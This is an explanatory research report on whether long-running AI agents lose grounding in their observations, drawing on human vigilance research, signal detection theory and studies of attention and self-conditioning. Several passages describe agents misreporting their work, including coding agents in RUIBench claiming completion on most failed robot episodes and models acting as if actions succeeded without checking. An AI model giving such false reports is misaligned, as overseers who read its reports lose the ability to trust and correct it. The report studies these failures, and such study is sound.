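# Whether long-running AI agents lose grounding in their observations

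## What it means for an agent to be grounded in its observations

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps. At each step, the model reads the material it has so far, writes some reasoning and chooses an action. Software around the model carries out the action and returns an observation, such as a screenshot, the output of a command or an error message. An agent is grounded to the degree that its reasoning and actions depend on its observations, so that different observations would change them. Grounding competes with the agent's prior, which is what the model would expect without the observation, based on its training or on text it wrote earlier in the same run.

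Agent runs have become long. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab et al., 2026), a benchmark of 108 desktop tasks, reports an average of 318 tool calls per task with Claude Opus 4.7, against about 30 in the first version. Over that many steps, an agent might come to rely less on what its environment returns and more on its prior. Testing this requires a measurable definition of grounding and a way to tell a loss of grounding from other failures in long runs.

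### The agent loop and the context

A computer-use agent works through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, illustrates the loop with a request to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The model requests a screenshot, and the developer's program captures the screen and sends back the image. The model then requests a click at certain coordinates, some typing or another screenshot, and continues until it writes a reply with no further requests. It can also request several actions in one reply, such as a click followed by typing, in which case it chooses what to type before it receives an image showing where the click landed. After a click, the program only has to return a short text such as "OK". That text is also an observation, but it confirms only that the program sent the click, not that the right window opened.

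A tool-using agent runs the same loop with text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model either answers the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. Codex runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each new prompt begins with the entire old one, unchanged, so the prompt grows with every call.

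A model's context is all the text and images it can read when it produces its next step, and observations take up most of it. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that observations accounted for over 85% of the tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) by the end of a web-search run. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that they made up about 84% of a coding agent's average turn. In terms of volume, then, an agent's own reasoning does not crowd out its observations.

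Developers often change that balance because a model can read only so much at once and long prompts cost money. The context then differs from the trajectory, which is the full record of reasoning, actions and observations in order. Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter stand-in. Zhang and colleagues replaced all but the five most recent observations with placeholders and kept all the reasoning and tool calls. As a rough example, suppose each turn adds 85 tokens of observation and 15 of the agent's own text. If every observation is kept, observations make up 85% of the accumulated turns throughout. If only the last five are kept, they make up about 26% by turn 80, because the agent's own text keeps accumulating. A shift toward the agent's own text can therefore come from the software around the model as well as from the model.

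### The belief state

Each observation shows an agent only part of its environment. For example, *StateAct* (2026) points out that a screenshot may not reveal the files and application data that a desktop task changes. The usual formal model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, which the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) applies to language-model agents. In this model, the environment has a true state, the agent receives a partial view of it after each action, and the agent has to maintain a belief state, which is a running estimate of the true state.

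In the ideal case, the agent updates this estimate by Bayes' rule. It starts from its previous belief, predicts the effect of its last action, and then weighs each possible state by how likely that state was to produce the observation it received. Suppose an agent clicks "Save" and puts the probability that the file saved at 0.95. A warning box then appears, which happens after 1% of successful saves and 90% of failed ones. The probability that the file saved should drop to about 0.17. If the agent had already found the new file in the folder, and so started from 0.999, the same warning should lower the probability only to about 0.92. When a strong expectation rests on earlier evidence, a conflicting observation should change it less, so a small change alone is not a sign that the agent has lost grounding.

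Most language-model agents store no such estimate. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, in which the software appends each action and observation to a history and the model infers the state of the world from that history at every step. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) says the central weakness of such agents is that they lack a "sufficient statistic of history", a compact summary that keeps everything in the past that is relevant to the future. An outsider also has no stored estimate to inspect, but can ask the model what it takes to be true, or change its inputs and measure its outputs.

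### A test of grounding

The second approach yields a definition. Take an agent at some step of a run and hold the task and the history fixed. Replace the latest observation with a different one that would have been equally plausible at that point. Then compare the probabilities of the agent's next actions in the two cases. With *h* for the history, *o* for the real observation and *o′* for the replacement, the movement for an action *a* is

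|*p*(*a* | *h*, *o*) − *p*(*a* | *h*, *o′*)|

If replacing an observation with one that calls for a different action doesn't change the agent's action probabilities, the agent is not using the observation, however sensible its reasoning sounds.

*Run, Read Back, Refine* (2026), a paper on agents for electronic circuit design, describes a related concept called the "grounding gap". This is the distance between the belief an agent could reach with observations from the running system and the belief it would hold from its prior alone. The gap measures how much the agent could learn from observing, while the replacement test measures how much of that affects its actions.

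When a test replaces an agent's observation, the substitute needs to be plausible, because an absurd one would measure the model's reaction to absurdity. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Observation-Calibrated Self-Distillation* (2026) gets plausible substitutes by borrowing observations from other runs, at steps where the agent had taken the same type of action. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) edited single facts in ALFWorld, a collection of text games about household chores. They added or removed the object the agent was looking for, or reported a successful action as a failure, and kept the game's usual wording. Their measure, responsiveness, is 1 when the agent's choice fully follows the edit and 0 when the edit makes no difference. As a control, they made edits that should not matter, such as listing the same objects in another order. In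 the strongest of their six models, these control edits changed the actions about as much as sampling the model again did.

A success rate cannot replace this test. The strongest model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning, solved 91.8% of the unfamiliar games, and it still solved 74.6% when Chen and Chen blanked out every observation. This is partly because the game also gives the agent a list of permitted actions at each step, and "take bowl" appears on the list only if there is a bowl to take. The model's responsiveness was 0.50 to edits of the observation alone and 0.69 when the list changed to match. An experimenter who edits only the observation will therefore sometimes record that the agent ignored it when the agent was reading the same fact from the list. The list does not fully explain why the model ignored edits, because responsiveness was 0.03 when both the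 observation and the list indicated that a successful action had failed.

### What a decline over a run would look like

This report examines the claim that, for equally informative observations, the movement in the test shrinks as the agent takes more steps. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a household agent needs a knife.

| | Probability of searching, knife just seen | Probability of searching, no knife seen | Difference |
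|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Step 80 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

An agent that has not seen a knife behaves the same way early and late in a run, but the effect of seeing one changes. At step 80, when a knife is in front of the agent, it still goes looking for one six times in ten.

Wang and colleagues call this kind of lapse observational neglect. They illustrate it with an agent whose observation lists a knife on the table but whose next thought is that it still needs to find one. A single lapse like this is weak evidence that grounding declines over a long run, because in the invented example it also happens one time in ten at step 5. A high rate of neglect does not show a decline either. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports that agents regularly came across task solutions that researchers had planted in the environment and carried on without using them, but it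 does not claim that this gets worse as a run proceeds. Chen and Chen did not compare early steps with late ones either. Their agents saw only the last two steps of history, and a responsiveness of 0.03 could hardly fall any further.

Counting lapses in finished runs can also be misleading, because a lapse can make a run longer. An agent that overlooks the knife keeps searching, so neglect would be more common in long runs even if length did nothing to cause it.

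The condition "equally informative" is hard to meet, because by step 80 an agent may have good reasons to discount what it sees, as with the file it had already found in the folder. A fair comparison has to give the early and late agents the same relevant evidence while varying how much came before. It also needs many cases. Chen and Chen drew eight samples for each prompt, and with eight on each side, the late difference of 0.3 would have a standard error of about 0.2.

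### Four failures that look alike

An agent's performance can really decline over a long run without any loss of grounding. In another invented example, an agent filling in an expense claim enters $412 at step 80, but the receipt is for $421. This error could have at least four different causes, and an experimenter could tell them apart by changing one thing and letting the agent try again.

| Failure | How the wrong figure came about | What a change would show |
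|---|---|---|
| Neglect of the newest observation | The receipt is on the screen at step 80, but the agent enters the figure it expected | Put a different amount on the screen: the entry stays at $412 |
| Failure to recall an old observation | The agent saw the receipt at step 12 and now gets the amount wrong | Show the receipt again: the entry becomes $421 |
| Accumulated earlier mistakes | The agent mistyped the amount into a spreadsheet at step 30 and now copies it faithfully | Correct the spreadsheet: the entry becomes $421 |
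| Goal drift | The agent reads $421 correctly, but is now trying to get the form accepted, and the form rejects claims above $415 | Restate the user's request: the entry becomes $421 |

Only the first is a failure of grounding in the sense of the test. Failed recall comes close, but the agent may no longer have access to the old observation. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a computer-use model, keeps at most 20 screenshots in view, so an image from step 12 would normally be gone long before step 80. Another close case is when the agent never obtained the information. *ACCORD* (2026) describes agents that locate a note or record, skip reading it, and write their next action for a format they have assumed. These agents are relying on their prior, but they aren't neglecting an observation because they never made one.

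Accumulated errors alone can cause a steep decline in success on longer tasks. The openJiuwen Team (2026) observes in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* that an uncaught error on a computer screen becomes the starting point for every later step. Suppose an agent has a 0.99 probability of getting each step right, never improves or deteriorates, and cannot recover from an error. It would finish 74% of tasks that need 30 consecutive steps but only 4% of those that need 318, even though its grounding would be the same at step 300 as at step 3. We should therefore expect success to fall as the horizon (the number of dependent steps a task requires) grows, even if long-running agents do not lose grounding.

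Goal drift, in which an agent departs from its assigned goal during a run, also differs from a loss of grounding, because the agent may read every observation correctly and still use it for the wrong purpose.

Real runs mix these failures. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, sort failures into seven categories and stress that one run can fall under several. In one of their examples, a command fails because the agent lacks permission, but the agent keeps issuing commands that depend on it. The first of these dependent commands is a case of neglect, and the later ones inherit its error. Someone reading only the end of the trajectory would see a confused agent and no obvious cause.

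### Why overseers care

People who supervise agents seldom watch each step. They read the agent's reports, and an ungrounded agent can fluently describe a situation that does not exist. Anthropic warns developers that its model sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without checking the results. *RAGEN-2* (2026) tracked agents during reinforcement learning and found that their reasoning stayed fluent and varied while depending less and less on the input, starting well before their success rate fell. The reasoning became less dependent on the input over the course of training, not over the steps of a run, but the result shows that reasoning can be fluent without being grounded.

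The clearest figures on false reports come from simulated robots. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had two coding agents control robot arms through 30 tasks and compared what the agents claimed with what had physically happened. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex at the end of 70.9%. In most cases the agent had already received evidence of the failure. On a subset of 23 tasks, a fresh judge that saw only the final camera frames the agent had received identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model with an empty context, so the model could interpret those frames. But the judge had no long history and only had to decide whether the task had succeeded, and the comparison doesn't show which of those made the difference.

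## What human vigilance research found, and how far it applies

People who watch for rare signals notice fewer of them as the watch goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. It resembles the suspected decline in agents because the watcher still receives the relevant information but acts on less of it. Since the 1940s, researchers have run experiments to measure the human decline and find what changes in the watcher. Most of the proposed causes do not apply to a language model, but much of the method for measuring the decline does.

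### The clock test and its successors

During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by radar, and the longer they watched, the more often they missed blips. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes the test he designed. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one each second, and participants reported whenever it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, about once every hundred movements.

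*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and then more gradually. Other experiments have found larger losses. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories. One falls from about 85% to 75%, and the other two fall from around 70% to just over 50%. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) pooled 37 studies that used simple visual signals and found that the loss was essentially complete after about 35 minutes. The loss was small for stationary signals, and Teichner attributed the larger losses with moving signals partly to tired eyes.

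Mackworth also tried several ways of preventing the decline. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered completely. Others received a telephone message after an hour urging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. A third group watched a second display, which showed an aircraft entering a "danger zone", and was told to expect more signals there, but this made no difference.

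The typical curve, steep at first and then flatter, describes groups better than individuals. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note that individual watchers rarely follow it closely. They also note that many studies report only an average for the whole task, which hides how performance changes over time.

### Separating sensitivity from caution

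A watcher can miss a signal because it looked like everything else, or because it looked a little suspicious but not enough to report. Both kinds of miss lower the detection rate equally, so signal detection theory separates them by also counting false alarms, which are reports of signals that were not there.

The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence. Signals give more on average, but the two distributions overlap, so the observer has to set a threshold and report anything above it. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a higher value means a more cautious observer. Both follow from the hit rate *H* (the share of signals reported) and the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of non-signals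 reported):

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.85) is about 1.04. The following example gives two ways one observer's hit rate could fall from 85% to 70%.

| | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 10% | 2.32 | 0.12 |
| End, if false alarms halve | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
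| End, if false alarms double | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |

If false alarms halve, most of the drop in hits comes from the observer becoming more cautious about reporting signals. The change in criterion alone would have lowered hits to about 73%, and the change in sensitivity alone only to about 83%. If false alarms double, the observer is about as willing to report signals as before but much worse at telling them from non-signals.

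This calculation becomes unreliable when false alarms are very rare, as they are in most vigilance experiments. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that once false alarms are at or near zero, they cannot fall further to reveal growing caution. Suppose an observer with a true *d′* of 4 becomes more cautious, so that *c* rises from 1.0 to 1.5. Hits fall from 84% to 69%. With 300 non-signals in each half of the watch, the observer will most likely make no false alarms in either half. Because *z*(0) is infinite, experimenters often enter half a false alarm instead of none. The calculated *d′* would then fall from about 3.9 to 3.4, although the observer's sensitivity had not changed.

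### What declines during a watch

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity falls. That year, as Klein and Feltmate recount, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decrement to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that *d′* fell. Parasuraman later proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, with an average effect size of 0.71.

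Thomson and colleagues objected that the false-alarm problem could explain many such losses. They asked participants to report names of four-legged creatures, and gave one group occasional lures, which were names of other creatures. The lures drew enough false alarms for a proper calculation of sensitivity. When Thomson and colleagues compared responses to targets and lures, they found that participants had become more cautious but no less sensitive.

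A third possibility is that the observer sometimes stops attending altogether. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, separated such lapses from the other two changes by varying the strength of the signal. A graph of reports against signal strength normally rises from near 0% to near 100%. Greater caution moves the whole curve toward stronger signals, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its ceiling, because an observer who isn't attending will miss even strong signals. McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last blocks of a watch by 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes.

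Later work supports increases in lapses and caution more firmly than a loss of sensitivity. Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the experiment online and found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of more caution, but only "anecdotal" evidence of lower sensitivity. A commentary, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the method to existing data from 553 people and found that lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* also reports changes in caution and lapses but not in sensitivity. Sensitivity may still fall in some tasks, and Klein and Feltmate think ruling this out everywhere would be unwarranted. But a fall in detections is poor evidence that people have become less able to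 recognize a signal.

### Why people decline

The oldest of the main modern explanations is that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can restore it. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) still calls this resource theory the dominant paradigm. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which harder tasks produced steeper declines and lack of sleep worsened performance. Experiments described in *Vigilance and Target Detection* are harder for resource theory to explain. People in them monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and missed many signals from the start, but their performance declined little or not at all.

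In underload theories, monotony causes the decline instead, because bored watchers do the task mindlessly or let their thoughts wander. People report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on, and they sometimes do better when the task is more varied or comes with a second task, which supports these theories. Depletion and underload may both contribute. One study found a decline at low and high mental load but not at moderate load, though a later study did not reproduce this.

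A third account holds that the resources stay constant but control over them weakens. The mind wanders by default, and the watcher becomes less able to hold it on the task. Hemmerich and colleagues report one study in which people whose detection fell more also tended to lose more cognitive control, but the correlation was small, and another study found no loss of control over time. In opportunity-cost models, attention shifts because the watcher unconsciously weighs the task against more rewarding uses of attention. Rewards improve performance, though only briefly. This effect and that of Mackworth's telephone message are easier to explain if the watcher was still able to do the task.

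Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will cover all the results. They also describe a simpler explanation, based on expectation, that accounts only for the change in caution. In this account, participants start by overestimating how often signals will appear, then learn the true rate as they watch, so they report signals less often. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation.

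### The effect of rare targets

The expectation account matters most when signals are rare. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. They varied the share of trials with this target from 2% to 36%. As Klein and Feltmate report, hits and false alarms increased with the share of targets, so people were more willing to report when targets were common. Their criterion for reporting a target also became stricter over time, especially when targets were rare, while *d′* stayed the same.

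Some of this caution is rational. If a signal has probability *p*, and a miss costs the same as a false alarm, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d′*

For the observer in the earlier example, with a *d′* of 2.32, this gives the following results.

| Share of events that are signals | Best criterion | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 88% | 12% |
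| 10% | 0.95 | 58% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1.98 | 21% | 0.08% |

When one event in a hundred is a signal, an observer who makes as few errors as possible will miss about four signals in five. In a search for submarines, a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, so the best criterion for reporting a signal is lower. An agent can face the same problem during a run. If nearly every action succeeds, an ambiguous sign of failure is probably harmless, but ignoring a real failure could ruin the task.

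### What carries over to a language model

The human findings apply directly to people who review agent runs, but a language model differs from a human observer. It has no body to tire, and its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same throughout a run. Only its context changes. A fresh instance of the same model, given the context from step 300, would choose its next action with the same probabilities as the original. Leaving the model idle for half an hour would not help. The nearest equivalent of Mackworth's rest break is to remove material from the context, which may also remove information the agent needs.

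This rules out depletion and boredom as literal explanations, though some researchers still use the vocabulary. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) defines fatigue by three measurements taken while a model writes: falling attention to the prompt, drift in the model's internal representations, and unusual levels of uncertainty about the next token. These are signs that long outputs are deteriorating, and none of them measures a resource that the model uses up.

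Expectation is a better candidate, because a model can pick up the rate of failures from its context. Two hundred successful actions are evidence that the next one will succeed. An experimenter could test this by varying the proportion of failures in histories of the same length. If that proportion determined how readily the agent accepted a new sign of failure, the cause would be the history's contents rather than how long the agent had been running.

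The measurement method carries over most easily. An experimenter can show an agent, at early and late steps, that its last action either failed or succeeded. Responding to a real failure is a hit, and treating a success as a failure is a false alarm. The movement in the replacement test is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the worked example with halved false alarms, this difference shrinks from 0.75 to 0.65, mostly because the observer has become more cautious. A smaller movement therefore does not prove that the agent has become worse at telling observations apart.

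The earlier example of the household agent and the knife shows a different pattern. If abandoning the search after seeing a knife counts as a hit, the agent's hits fall from 90% at step 5 to 40% at step 80, while its false alarms stay at 10%. Its *d′* falls from 2.56 to 1.03 and its *c* rises from 0 to 0.77, so it has become both less sensitive and more cautious. Greater caution alone would have reduced false alarms, so it cannot explain why the agent's rate stayed the same, or why false alarms rose in one experiment that gave models a 400-step task.

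An experimenter can also test for an equivalent of lapses by varying the evidence of failure, from a slightly changed icon to an explicit error message, and checking whether the agent sometimes ignores even the most obvious version. With a model, the experimenter can run the same step thousands of times from the same context, and so measure false-alarm rates that would be too low to estimate from a single human watch.

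Researchers have applied signal detection theory to models, though not to a decline over a run. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gave three models 168,000 trials of factual discrimination to test whether temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, shifts the criterion as rewards and penalties do in human experiments. Temperature changed both the criterion and sensitivity, so experiments that compare early and late steps should keep it fixed. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same distinction to study when models act. Its measure of sensitivity correlated with criterion-free scores on two outside benchmarks, QuestBench and When2Call (*r* = 0.70 and 0.81), which suggests that the measure captures something more general than performance on one test.

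### Vigilance tasks given to models

No published experiment appears to have given a language model a watch-keeping task modelled on Mackworth's, with rare signals among many similar events and a record of hits and false alarms over time. Some AI papers use "vigilance" to mean resistance to bad advice. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models on web navigation, online shopping and code review while another model advised them. Malicious advice lowered their success by an average of 40.6 percentage points. An agent that follows such advice acts too readily on incoming text, which is nearly the opposite of failing to notice it.

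*Reflection-Bench* (2024) borrows the oddball task from psychology to test whether a model notices an anomaly without being told to look for it. Each of its 50 prompts contains seven short sentences on one topic and one unrelated sentence, and the researchers score whether the model's comments pick up the unrelated one. The test is a poor match for a vigilance task because one sentence in eight is too frequent to count as a rare signal, and each prompt is too short to resemble a long period of monitoring.

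The experiment closest to a vigilance task is in Mao (2026), *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*. Three small open models repeated a simple tool call that failed at a set rate, from one call in five down to one in 10,000. Mao expected the models to say more about a failure as failures became rarer, then much less once they were extremely rare. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations peaked at 28.4 words at a failure rate of 5%, then levelled off at 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates instead of collapsing.

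This provides little evidence about whether models have a vigilance decrement. Mao varied how rare the failures were, not how long the model had been working, and the software summarized older history to keep the context short. No failures occurred at the three lowest failure rates in the main experiment, so Mao added runs with a guaranteed failure. Most importantly, asking a model to explain a failure draws its attention to the failure. Without that prompt, the models differed in whether they recognized the same failure as unusual, but Mao did not record the hits and false alarms needed to calculate their sensitivity.

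## Why a language model might come to favour its own text over new observations

A model's weights stay fixed during a run, so if its grounding declines, the cause must lie in the growing context and in how training taught the model to use it. Researchers have proposed several causes. A long context may spread the model's attention too thinly. The model may treat its own statements as evidence, or copy the pattern of its earlier replies. Agent training may also give it too little practice at modelling what its environment returns. These explanations make different predictions, so researchers can test them against each other. Agents could also fail more often on longer tasks even if none of these explanations were true.

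### Attention dilution

Before a model produces a token, its attention layers score every earlier token for relevance and turn the scores into weights that sum to one. Each weight is proportional to the exponential of the score. If an observation has *n* tokens, and each scores *b* higher than the *m* other tokens in the context, the observation's attention share is

*n*·e^*b* / (*n*·e^*b* + *m*)

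For an observation of 500 tokens, this gives the following shares.

| Score advantage *b* | 5,000 other tokens | 50,000 other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 2.3 | 50% | 9.1% |

If the observation has no advantage, its share falls from 9.1% to 1.0% as the rest of the context grows tenfold. Keeping the share at 9.1% requires an advantage of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, and each further tenfold growth in the rest of the context requires another 2.3.

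Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove a similar result for a single relevant token. If at least *m* competing tokens score within Δ of it, its share of attention is at most 1/(1 + *m*·e^−Δ). They also show that further reasoning may not help, because a newly written token can carry no more of the relevant information than the share of attention it gave to the source. In one test, they planted a bug in a code repository. The accuracy of Qwen3 models fell sharply as the surrounding code grew from 5 lines to as many as 10,000, and extra reasoning helped mainly when the context was short.

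A trained model can avoid dilution by learning to give relevant tokens much higher scores than other tokens. Designers can also change how scores become weights. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the context's size, which widens the gap between relevant and irrelevant tokens as the context grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces the usual formula with one that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. If *k* tokens are relevant, each can then keep a weight of 1/*k* however long the context is.

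Dilution also doesn't explain why an agent would favour its own text in particular. Most of an agent's context consists of older observations, which also take attention away from the newest one. If all tokens scored equally, each of the agent's own sentences would lose attention at the same rate as each observation, so the agent's text gains an advantage only if its tokens score higher.

This may happen when the observations are images. In *Look on Demand*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B as it began to answer science questions. Text tokens scored higher than image tokens in every layer, by a factor of about 2.5 on average. A screenshot could therefore start with a negative *b*, as in the top row of the table, and fall further behind the text as the agent wrote more. A tool result is text, so it should not have this disadvantage.

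If dilution is the cause, irrelevant text should weaken grounding about as much as an equal amount of the agent's own reasoning, provided both compete equally for attention. Repeating the observation should restore grounding. *LongGuard* (2026) reports a similar result for models that screen text for unsafe content. The models paid less attention to an unsafe passage as more distracting text surrounded it. When the researchers removed the dilution by repeating the passage, it received more attention at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so length alone did not explain the drop. If agents neglected new observations more often while giving them as much attention as before, that would be evidence against dilution.

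### The agent's own statements as evidence

A model might also attend to an observation and still let its own earlier statements outweigh it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain how this error can arise from learning by imitation. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. The model must then choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and becomes certain that box 1 contains the prize, although the probability is still one half.

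Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. If *θ* is the hidden state of the world, *a* the action and *o* the observation, the model's belief is

*P*(*θ* | *a*, *o*) ∝ *P*(*θ*) · *P*(*a* | *θ*) · *P*(*o* | *θ*, *a*)

The middle factor is the probability that the expert would have chosen this action in that state. It is evidence about the state when the expert acts, but not when the model does, so a correct calculation leaves it out for the model's own actions. Including it causes no error if the observations already reveal everything the expert knew. The same reasoning could apply to statements. People who write "the file is saved" have usually saved the file, so a model trained on their text may treat that sentence in its own output as evidence that the file is saved.

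Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Drifts*, describe a related conflict in models that answer questions about videos. They split the influences on the next reasoning token, *c*ₜ, into two terms, where *c*₍<t₎ is the reasoning so far, *q* the question and *v* the video:

*p*(*c*ₜ | *c*₍<t₎, *q*, *v*) ∝ exp(language prior + visual likelihood)

Luo and colleagues argue that the language prior, which depends on the text so far, is usually much larger than the visual likelihood, which depends on the video. They also argue that the visual likelihood weakens further as the model's attention shifts to the growing text. An invented detail can then affect everything the model writes afterwards, even if each later inference is logical.

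One study compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in three open models on ten video benchmarks. Reasoning often lowered accuracy, especially on quick perceptual judgments such as detecting a change of scene, but it helped with tasks such as counting actions. These results are consistent with models favouring their own text over the video, but the lower accuracy could also arise because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make ordinary mistakes.

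Repeated statements could outweigh an observation, as in this toy case. Suppose an agent starts with even odds on whether a file saved, and an error message favours "the file did not save" by 20 to 1, which is about 3.0 in natural log-odds. Suppose the agent has also written several times that the file saved, and wrongly counts each statement as 0.5 log-odds of evidence that it did.

| Earlier statements that the file saved | Log-odds that it did not save | Probability that it did not save |
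|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 7 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 10 | −2.0 | 12% |

Seven statements outweigh the error message, although the agent has learned nothing new since it wrote the first one. A statement that only restates an observation still in the context should get no weight. But if the software has deleted that observation, the statement may be the only remaining trace of it and should get some weight.

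The toy case exaggerates by giving every repetition the same weight. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the evidence from examples in a prompt as growing more slowly than their number. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar model, in which a belief tips after

*N*\* = (−*b*/*γ*)^(1/(1−*α*))

examples. Here *b* is the initial log-odds (not the attention advantage above), *γ* is the strength of the evidence and *α* is the discount for repetition. With *b* = −3 and *γ* = 0.5, the tipping point is 6 examples without a discount and about 13 with *α* = 0.3. Both papers fitted their models to material supplied in the prompt, so the discount for an agent's own statements could be different.

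Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether seeing its own earlier answer influences a model. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. The prompt showed the first answer in some trials and hid it in others. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown, although showing it gave the model no information it couldn't work out from the question. When the first answer was shown and the advice was left blank, the model never changed its answer.

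Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the model was simply copying the answer it was shown. They asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model rejected the displayed answer in 74.5% of these trials, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its own.

The same experiments are evidence against a general tendency to ignore new input. When its first answer was hidden, the model reacted to contrary advice about 2.6 times as strongly as Bayes' rule would justify. It still reacted twice as strongly as justified when the answer was visible, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing it. An agent accumulates a much longer history than one answer and one piece of advice, and advice in words differs from a screenshot or an error message. But if agents were similarly sensitive, a clear contradiction could outweigh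 many earlier statements.

Reasoning can reinforce a belief even without new input. A rational reasoner cannot predict the direction of its own next change of mind, because if it expected to become more confident, it should be more confident already. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested models against this standard by regressing each change in a model's expressed belief on the belief it started with. A rational reasoner should have a slope of zero. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject that used step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for debates about values. With a slope of 0.1, a model that starts at 80% would move upward by four percentage points more per reasoning step than one that starts at 40%. The paper did not test how the models responded to new outside evidence, so it does not show that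 they would resist a new observation.

If an agent treats its own statements as evidence, their content should matter more than their length. Ten statements that a file was saved should weaken the agent's response to an error about that file, while ten equally long statements about something else should not. Attributing the statements to another agent should reduce the effect. If unrelated text weakened the response as much, dilution would be the better explanation.

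### Copying the pattern of earlier replies

Language models are good at continuing patterns. Given a few worked examples in a prompt, they usually produce another in the same style. Some of their attention heads, called induction heads, match the current text to a similar earlier passage and raise the probability of whatever followed it. An agent's history may also act as a set of examples. After twenty replies that each end by clicking "Next", the pattern makes another click more likely, even if the latest screen shows an error. This could also explain self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

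Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found signs of such copying in the attention of agents. As a model wrote each token of a reply, it attended strongly to tokens near the same position in its previous replies. They call the model's resulting tendency to imitate its own replies conversational inertia. As histories grew, attention to earlier replies rose while attention to user messages, which carry the observations, stayed fairly stable. This counts against the idea that longer histories simply dilute attention to observations. However, the measurement combines all user messages, so attention could still have shifted from the newest message to older ones.

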